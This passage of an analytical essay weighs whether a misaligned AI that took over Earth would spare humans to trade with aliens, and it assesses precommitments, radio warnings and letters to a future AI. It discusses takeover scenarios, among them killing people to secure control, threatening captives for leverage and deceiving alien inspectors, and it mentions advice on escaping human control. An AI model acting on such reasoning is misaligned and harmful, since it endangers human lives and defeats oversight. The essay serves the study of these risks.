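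Greenblatt found it more natural for aliens to pay to keep humans alive than to pay only for records of them. He expects much of the effort to keep humans alive to come from a wish to respect their preferences, and many people would regard being scanned and destroyed as death. He would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans that the humans considered about as bad as being killed. Raemon replied that we might be more like trees than dogs to a vastly superior mind, and people who are kind to trees seldom consider what the trees would prefer.

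Raemon's argument is convincing if the aliens are scientists. They could learn how a species lived when it built its successor from eight billion scans made at the time of the takeover, whereas studying humans who had spent a billion years in a reserve would mainly teach them what a reserve does to people. Another commenter imagined a future AI telling humanity that simulations would serve its research far better than a preserved Earth, and that it could roll the simulations back to 1999.

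Altruistic aliens are harder to predict, but they too might settle for scans. By the time they arrive, they can't undo a killing, but they can still help a stored person by reviving her. If they paid the AI extra for having kept everyone alive, they would be rewarding its past conduct. This is the earlier argument about reputation, and it has the same problem that the AI's story would be hard to check.

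Suppose the AI has already decided to keep scans, and keeping living humans too would take another billionth of its resources. If it controls ten million galaxies, that is a hundredth of a galaxy, or about a billion stars. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting a buyer who insists on living humans, then to break even it needs that buyer to pay ten galaxies more for them than for scans. A buyer as rich as the AI would give up a millionth of its wealth, like someone with $100,000 giving up ten cents. That is a modest gift by human standards, but a million times the trillionth that Paul Christiano uses as his example of slight caring.

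A generous buyer could also put people in danger. Greenblatt mentions, as an unlikely possibility, that someone might use harm to humans as a threat, which would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. An AI that knew its customers cared about humans could threaten to torture the humans unless the customers paid more. Altruists who foresaw this might refuse to pay for captives at all. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that people who discuss AIs keeping humans alive rarely mention such risks at the same time.

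### Planning for a buyer in the distant future

At the time of the takeover, the AI would know very little about its possible customers. Another commenter on the essay compared the AI to someone who inherits an art object and can either throw it out to save space or store it for a dollar a year in case somebody turns up who values it far more. Raemon thought this uncertainty was another reason to choose scans, because an AI that later learned more about aliens could still revive people from the scans.

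The comparison applies only to a very patient AI, which is also the only kind with reason to protect its reputation among aliens. If the AI values each year even a millionth less than the one before, no payment from a buyer 500 million years away could matter to it.

Even a perfectly patient AI wouldn't risk its power for a possible sale to aliens, so the prospect of a sale would protect people least when the AI had the most reason to kill them. If killing most people raised its chance of staying in control by one in a million, that would be worth a thousand times the billionth of its resources it might give up to keep them alive. It could still try to scan the brains of the dead, as in *AI 2027*, but only if it already had enough robots to reach billions of bodies before the brains decayed. An AI that used a virus early, while it was weak, probably wouldn't have them. It could keep genomes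 and a copy of the internet, but nearly everyone's mind would be lost.

### Would anyone give up a billionth?

An AI can sell humans without caring about them, but only if someone wants to buy them. Buyers who aren't scientists must care enough about a defeated species to give up some of their own resources. Greenblatt and his critics disagree about whether the AI itself would care that much, and the same question applies to these buyers.

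The critic who thought an AI might like humans but like a galaxy more argued that an AI would need some extra reason, such as a taste for variety, to devote a little of its resources to each of its goals. In the critic's example, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, and doesn't fill one per cent of the pantry with apples.

Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he had meant being willing to give up a small fraction of one's wealth, and that he would call the fruit example a slight preference instead. He added that people often care about more than how matter ends up arranged. He thought that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The critic agreed that this describes some human behaviour but doubted that it fits an AI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Another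 reader thought that caring in fixed fractions was a human insensitivity to scale, and that an advanced mind would be unlikely to share this insensitivity because it would damage many of the mind's abilities.

Yudkowsky uses a billionaire to answer people who think the size of the solar system will protect humanity even from an AI that doesn't care about it. The Earth receives about the same share of the sun's output as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he is rich. Readers objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, and that people would be asking the AI to let them keep something they already had, which is easier to grant than a random wish. Yudkowsky is still right that the fact that a sacrifice is small doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to make it, but the example doesn't show how likely an AI is to have such a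 reason.

Even a tiny fraction of an AI's resources can be large enough in absolute terms that spending it on humans looks wasteful. One commenter estimated that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable could perform 10³⁹ operations in a second, as many as all existing computers would perform in about three billion years. The commenter concluded that no misaligned AI would keep people in their bodies. Greenblatt replied by asking whether humans who found a planet inhabited by aliens would kill them to turn the planet into computers. He thought it reasonably plausible that an AI would also have some respect for the wishes of existing beings.

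Nobody has evidence about how a superintelligence would weigh such things, so Greenblatt's estimate of 35 per cent for an AI's own kindness is hard to improve on. But he accepts that it is correlated with his estimate for trade. If minds that think for long enough tend to lose any slight concern for humans, both the AI and the aliens it trades with will probably be indifferent, and the chance that at least one motive exists is lower than 84 per cent.

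Greenblatt also notes that it could be enough for a tiny fraction of possible buyers to spend a fair share of their resources on people like us. This is plausible for acausal trade, which might involve an enormous number of civilisations. But if only one civilisation in a thousand is such a buyer, an AI with a dozen or so neighbours will probably not meet one. A neighbour with no interest in humans could still buy scans to resell further away, since they are easy to copy and carry, though it would pay less if it had to wait another billion years for its own customer. Living humans would be much harder to pass along.

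### None of these buyers needs a second AI

The AI can supply everything in the table while keeping humans confined. Scans and genomes can't build anything, and an upload can run on hardware the AI controls. Even a buyer who wanted people to live freely in their bodies could be satisfied with a guarded star system. One of Greenblatt's readers expected humans to care about what weaker aliens wanted, but still thought we probably wouldn't let those aliens have a superintelligence.

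The first AI would get the best price as the only seller, so a rival would also hurt its sales. The rival would have its own copies of the genomes and scans, or could make them, and could sell them to the same aliens for less.

Some aliens might want to study a rival AI. If people had already built one, the first AI would have a reason to save the rival's code after defeating it, as it might save human brain scans. It wouldn't need to leave the rival running or give it any territory. If a free rival would take a quarter of ten million galaxies, aliens would have to offer 2.5 million galaxies more for its freedom than for a copy of its code to make up for the loss.

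## Could people alter the AI's calculation in advance?

An AI that takes over Earth will have to guess what aliens want, and people could try to influence that guess while they still control the planet. Writers on internet forums have suggested promising to punish misaligned AIs, warning other galaxies by radio, and leaving letters for a future AI.

### A promise to punish

*Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, a LessWrong post, proposes a precommitment: binding yourself in advance to act in a set way, even if doing so later goes against your interests. Humanity would broadcast what it knows about aligning AI and promise how a superintelligence aligned with humans would treat any other AI it met.

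1. If the other AI doesn't share its makers' values, ours will fight it or fill space with whatever it most dislikes.
2. If it does share them, but its makers heard the promise and didn't make the same one, ours will still treat it as an enemy.
3. If its makers did make the same promise, and its code proves this, ours will share the universe with it.

People whose own AI went wrong would have to rely on aliens whose AI had turned out well. If enough aliens promised to fight misaligned AIs, a misaligned AI from Earth would expect to meet enemies, and might give some weight to human values to appease them. The scheme is a form of insurance, like the pact in Alexander's story. Each civilisation agrees to fight other civilisations' misaligned AIs if its own AI turns out well, in return for their help if it turns out badly.

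Aliens who promise nothing still benefit from everyone else's promises, and their AI never has to fight a war for strangers. If all civilisations reason like this, none of them will promise anything. The post adds the second rule to stop this free-riding. Making "the same promise" includes promising to punish those who don't make it, so in principle the rule enforces itself. But an aligned AI would then have to attack people who had only declined to join, and the post concedes that they might deserve gentler treatment. The threat also applies only to aliens who have heard the message, so aliens might do better not to listen for it.

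Some aliens might be unable to comply. A reader commenting on *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI* imagined aliens explaining that their only workable way of aligning an AI ruled out such a promise. The author answered that an honest attempt should count. The reader then asked whether aliens should try even if trying would probably make their AI misaligned.

How much would a misaligned AI give up to avoid these enemies? The post assumes that an AI's resources grow with the cube of its age, because it expands in every direction, and that its chance of winning a war is proportional to its resources. If the AI from Earth has been expanding for *t* years and the alien AI for *u*, the first one's chance of losing is

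*u*³/(*t*³ + *u*³).

Suppose the AI leaves Earth at about the same time as the broadcast, and aliens build an aligned AI as soon as they hear it. If both AIs expand at 90 per cent of light speed, the alien AI will be about a nineteenth as old as Earth's when they meet, and Earth's AI will have a one in 7,000 chance of losing. If it values every galaxy equally, it would give up at most about 1,500 galaxies out of ten million to remove that risk. At half light speed, the chance of losing is 3.6 per cent, so it would give up at most that share of its galaxies. Keeping humans alive would take far less than either amount, but neither risk is large enough to justify letting a rival take a quarter of everything.

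All this depends on the AI believing the promise. Humans cannot yet bind any superintelligence, so they could offer proof only after solving the alignment problem. The reader who imagined those aliens noted that even then, an AI could fool inspectors by switching programs whenever an alien scanner came near. Keeping the promise would also be wasteful, because a war between a human-aligned AI and a misaligned one would destroy resources that both wanted. By the time the two met, the war would come too late to deter anyone from mistreating their makers.

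The same reader also called the promise a hawk strategy, which works only if the other side backs down, and pointed out that humans would be announcing it while still small and weak. If a paperclip AI were already on its way to Earth, it would learn that humans refused to compromise. The author agreed and concluded that the idea was "really horrible". The original post also made a more modest suggestion, that AI developers on Earth might make such promises to one another, and they can at least talk to each other.

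### Warnings to other galaxies

In *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, James Miller, who co-wrote the paper on AIs that change their goals to win trust, and the futurist Alexey Turchin think an AI could spread fastest by radioing aliens a program that took over their civilisation once they ran it. They therefore argue that people should use the transmitters, while they still control them, to warn aliens never to run or build anything based on a message from Earth without first verifying that no malicious AI sent it. The warning would also include the request to reward AIs that treat their makers well.

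Miller and Turchin hope to influence the AI on Earth as much as they hope to influence the aliens. If the warning slowed the AI's expansion, the AI would gain less from a takeover and might be less willing to risk one. It also couldn't quickly find out whether anyone had heard the warning. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so a reply to a message sent there would take at least five million years to arrive. If the AI's ships left when the message was sent and travelled at 90 per cent of light speed, they would arrive about 280,000 years after it, which would give the aliens time to prepare.

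Aliens might listen without replying, so even five million years of silence would not show that nobody had heard the warning. But the AI would have been uncertain about aliens even without the warning, and the LessWrong post *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* needs only that uncertainty for its argument about reputation. The warning can only make it more likely that any aliens know what happened on Earth and care about it. The AI would also know exactly how strong the signal was and where people had aimed it, so it could work out who might have received it.

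*The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues, 2012) provides figures for a rough estimate. Aliens with one square kilometre of antenna could detect a very narrow signal from the Goldstone station in California, part of the Deep Space Network that Miller and Turchin suggest using, from up to 90,000 light years away. They could detect a fast signal carrying a lot of information from only about 4.5 light years away. The range grows with the square root of the antenna's area, so aliens in Andromeda would need about 770 square kilometres of antenna, roughly the land area of New York City, to pick up the narrow signal. For the fast signal, they would need a dish nearly half as wide as the sun.

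The narrow signal carries about one bit every ten seconds, so a thousand-word warning would take five or six days to send. That makes the plan less absurd than some critics assumed. But the aliens would need to have a huge antenna pointed at Earth in the right week and tuned to the right frequency. Haqq-Misra and colleagues think an effective attempt would require transmitting for hundreds or thousands of years, and people who expect a superintelligence soon don't have that long.

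Older alien civilisations probably wouldn't need the warning. One commenter on *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* estimated that a civilisation either destroys itself or grows wiser within a couple of centuries of inventing radio, so hardly any would receive the message during that period. The request to reward AIs that spare their makers might still be useful, since civilisations of any age could act on it.

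### Would a warning put humans in danger?

Critics of the plan worry that any message invites an attack. Miller and Turchin reply that aliens able to harm us can almost certainly tell from Earth's atmosphere that it hosts life. Haqq-Misra and colleagues found that astronomical and military radars are much easier to detect than any deliberate message people had sent. Together, these points are a good answer to the worry about revealing Earth's position, at least for a brief message. But the warning would also tell aliens that humans are about to build something that could destroy them.

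Miller and Turchin think that if aliens are watching us, they are unlikely to let us create an AI that could consume the galaxy, and might stop us peacefully or by "total annihilation". *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) describes aliens who attack because they want to make the galaxy a better place, rather than out of selfishness. Such aliens might be the most likely to punish an AI for killing its makers, but a warning could also persuade them that the makers were too reckless to leave alone.

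Aliens who received a warning from Earth might well arrive too late to prevent anything. If they lived 100 light years away, they could not reach Earth until at least 200 years after people sent it. By then, a misaligned AI might be in charge, or the aliens might attack humans who had built a safe one. Even if the aliens did not attack, those humans would have taught them to distrust every later message from Earth, a drawback that Miller and Turchin acknowledge.

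*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) argues that it is "fundamentally undecidable" whether contact with aliens would benefit or harm humanity overall. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) argues that an international debate on messaging should consider the risks. But according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), no policy currently limits deliberate messages, and their senders act without the consent of most people. A single group with a transmitter could therefore expose everyone to the risks.

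Listening is less dangerous because it reveals nothing to aliens. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) proposes looking for beacons from friendly aliens as a way to reduce the risks that humans create for themselves. Miller and Turchin also see a case for listening if people expect to build a misaligned AI anyway, because advice from aliens who had aligned their own AI might be the only way to avoid that outcome. But people would have to be sure that the advice was not the kind of trap that the warning describes.

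### Letters to a future AI

People could write to the AI instead of to aliens. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) collects about 40 arguments for sparing humanity, many of them based on small chances of large losses. Turchin asks the AI to spend a millionth of its resources on people, and if it must kill them, to freeze or scan their brains first. He also recalls Rolf Nelson's 2007 promise that if people built a friendly AI, it would simulate the rogue AIs they might have built instead and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real rogue AI could then never be certain that it wasn't in one of these simulations.

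*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar plea, and Chakrabarti (2025) revised it as *Epistle to the Successor*. Both letters repeat the argument that aliens may judge an AI by how it treated its makers. Chakrabarti adds that an AI spread over many light years will create agents it can't fully control, and that sparing its own makers may help establish a norm that later protects it from those agents.

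Chakrabarti concedes that a superintelligence would probably know the arguments already and be able to refute them. Turchin accepts that it would reach his conclusions unaided, but fears that it might reach them too late. He is writing mainly for what he calls a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He spent a year on most of his arguments, and estimates that an AI thinking 100 times as fast would need days to work through them. A letter could therefore matter if the AI decided what to do about humans within those few days, though the AI would have to be capable of taking over the world and still not have noticed that killing everyone might be a mistake.

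Turchin argues that there may never be a time when killing everyone makes an AI safer from human attack. A young AI needs people to keep the power stations running, and once it can manage without them, they can probably no longer destroy it. However, people who can't hurt the AI themselves might still build a rival that can, so this argument doesn't remove the AI's motive to stop them first.

A letter can also contain promises, which an AI could not deduce from logic alone. The 2023 letter promises kindness to any AI that respects humanity, if its writers ever have power over a simulation containing that AI, though they admit they can't commit the rest of civilisation to this. Turchin weakens his credibility by including arguments he considers weak, in the hope that one will work, and by claiming to know a secret that would benefit most misaligned AIs. An AI would have good reason to discount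 testimony from someone so openly trying to influence it.

Letters might work better as training data than as arguments. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Extra documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent, while extra documents about misaligned AIs made misaligned behaviour notably more common. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

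This is better evidence than anything in the letters, but it doesn't clearly support writing them. The helpful documents described AIs behaving well, whereas a plea not to kill everyone describes an AI that might. Stories about AIs that treat people decently could be more useful. Other training data could also counteract a letter's influence, including a reply with the same main title, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, which gives a future AI reasons not to preserve humanity and advice on escaping human control.

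Turchin tries to protect rival AIs. He worries that an AI will read in the safety literature that the first superintelligence must stop all others, and treat this as an instruction. He advises AIs that don't know which of them is strongest to merge their goals in proportion to their resources, as in a values handshake. Since they will all have read the same advice, each can expect the others to follow it. But the advice doesn't apply to an AI that already rules Earth alone, because it knows that it is the strongest. Chakrabarti's letter could make things worse for a rival. It suggests that a human-aligned AI might be hiding and might fight back if the AI reading the letter harms people, which gives that reader a reason to hunt for it.

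### Do these plans distract from making AI safe?

| Plan | What it would take | Can people undo it? | Could it protect humans? | Could it protect an Earth-born rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to punish | An aligned superintelligence willing to fight costly wars | They can break the promise, but not recall the broadcast | Yes, if aliens make the same promise and the AI believes them | No |
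| Warning by radio | Existing transmitters, for years or centuries | No | Slightly, but it might also provoke an attack | No, since it teaches aliens to fear AIs from Earth |
| Letters | Almost nothing | Only by removing them before training | Slightly, mainly from a young AI | Perhaps one that is already running |

A reader of the 2023 letter asked why anyone should plead with an AI that doesn't exist yet rather than with the people trying to build it. Miller and Turchin acknowledge that campaigning to warn aliens could also make the whole AI safety movement look strange. Fallback plans may also reassure people too much. Another reader wrote that the letter had eased severe anxiety about AI. That helped the reader, but a government that felt similarly reassured might do less to prevent an AI takeover.

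Turchin replies that messages to an AI are the last line of defence. He would first try to prevent or delay dangerous AI, then align it, catch it if it turned against people, and keep it contained. A message matters only if all of this fails, and it takes little effort to write. He puts the chance that it would make a dangerous AI safer at about 1 per cent.

Even if that guess is right, a small distraction could cancel out the benefit. Suppose the chance of a misaligned takeover is 20 per cent, and a letter would save humanity in one takeover out of a hundred. The letter would then reduce the chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points. If promoting it drew away enough effort to raise the chance of a takeover above about 20.2 per cent, people would be safer without it. One person writing in their spare time is unlikely to have that effect, but an international campaign to signal Andromeda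 could, especially if it used up the time and goodwill of people who would otherwise work on alignment.
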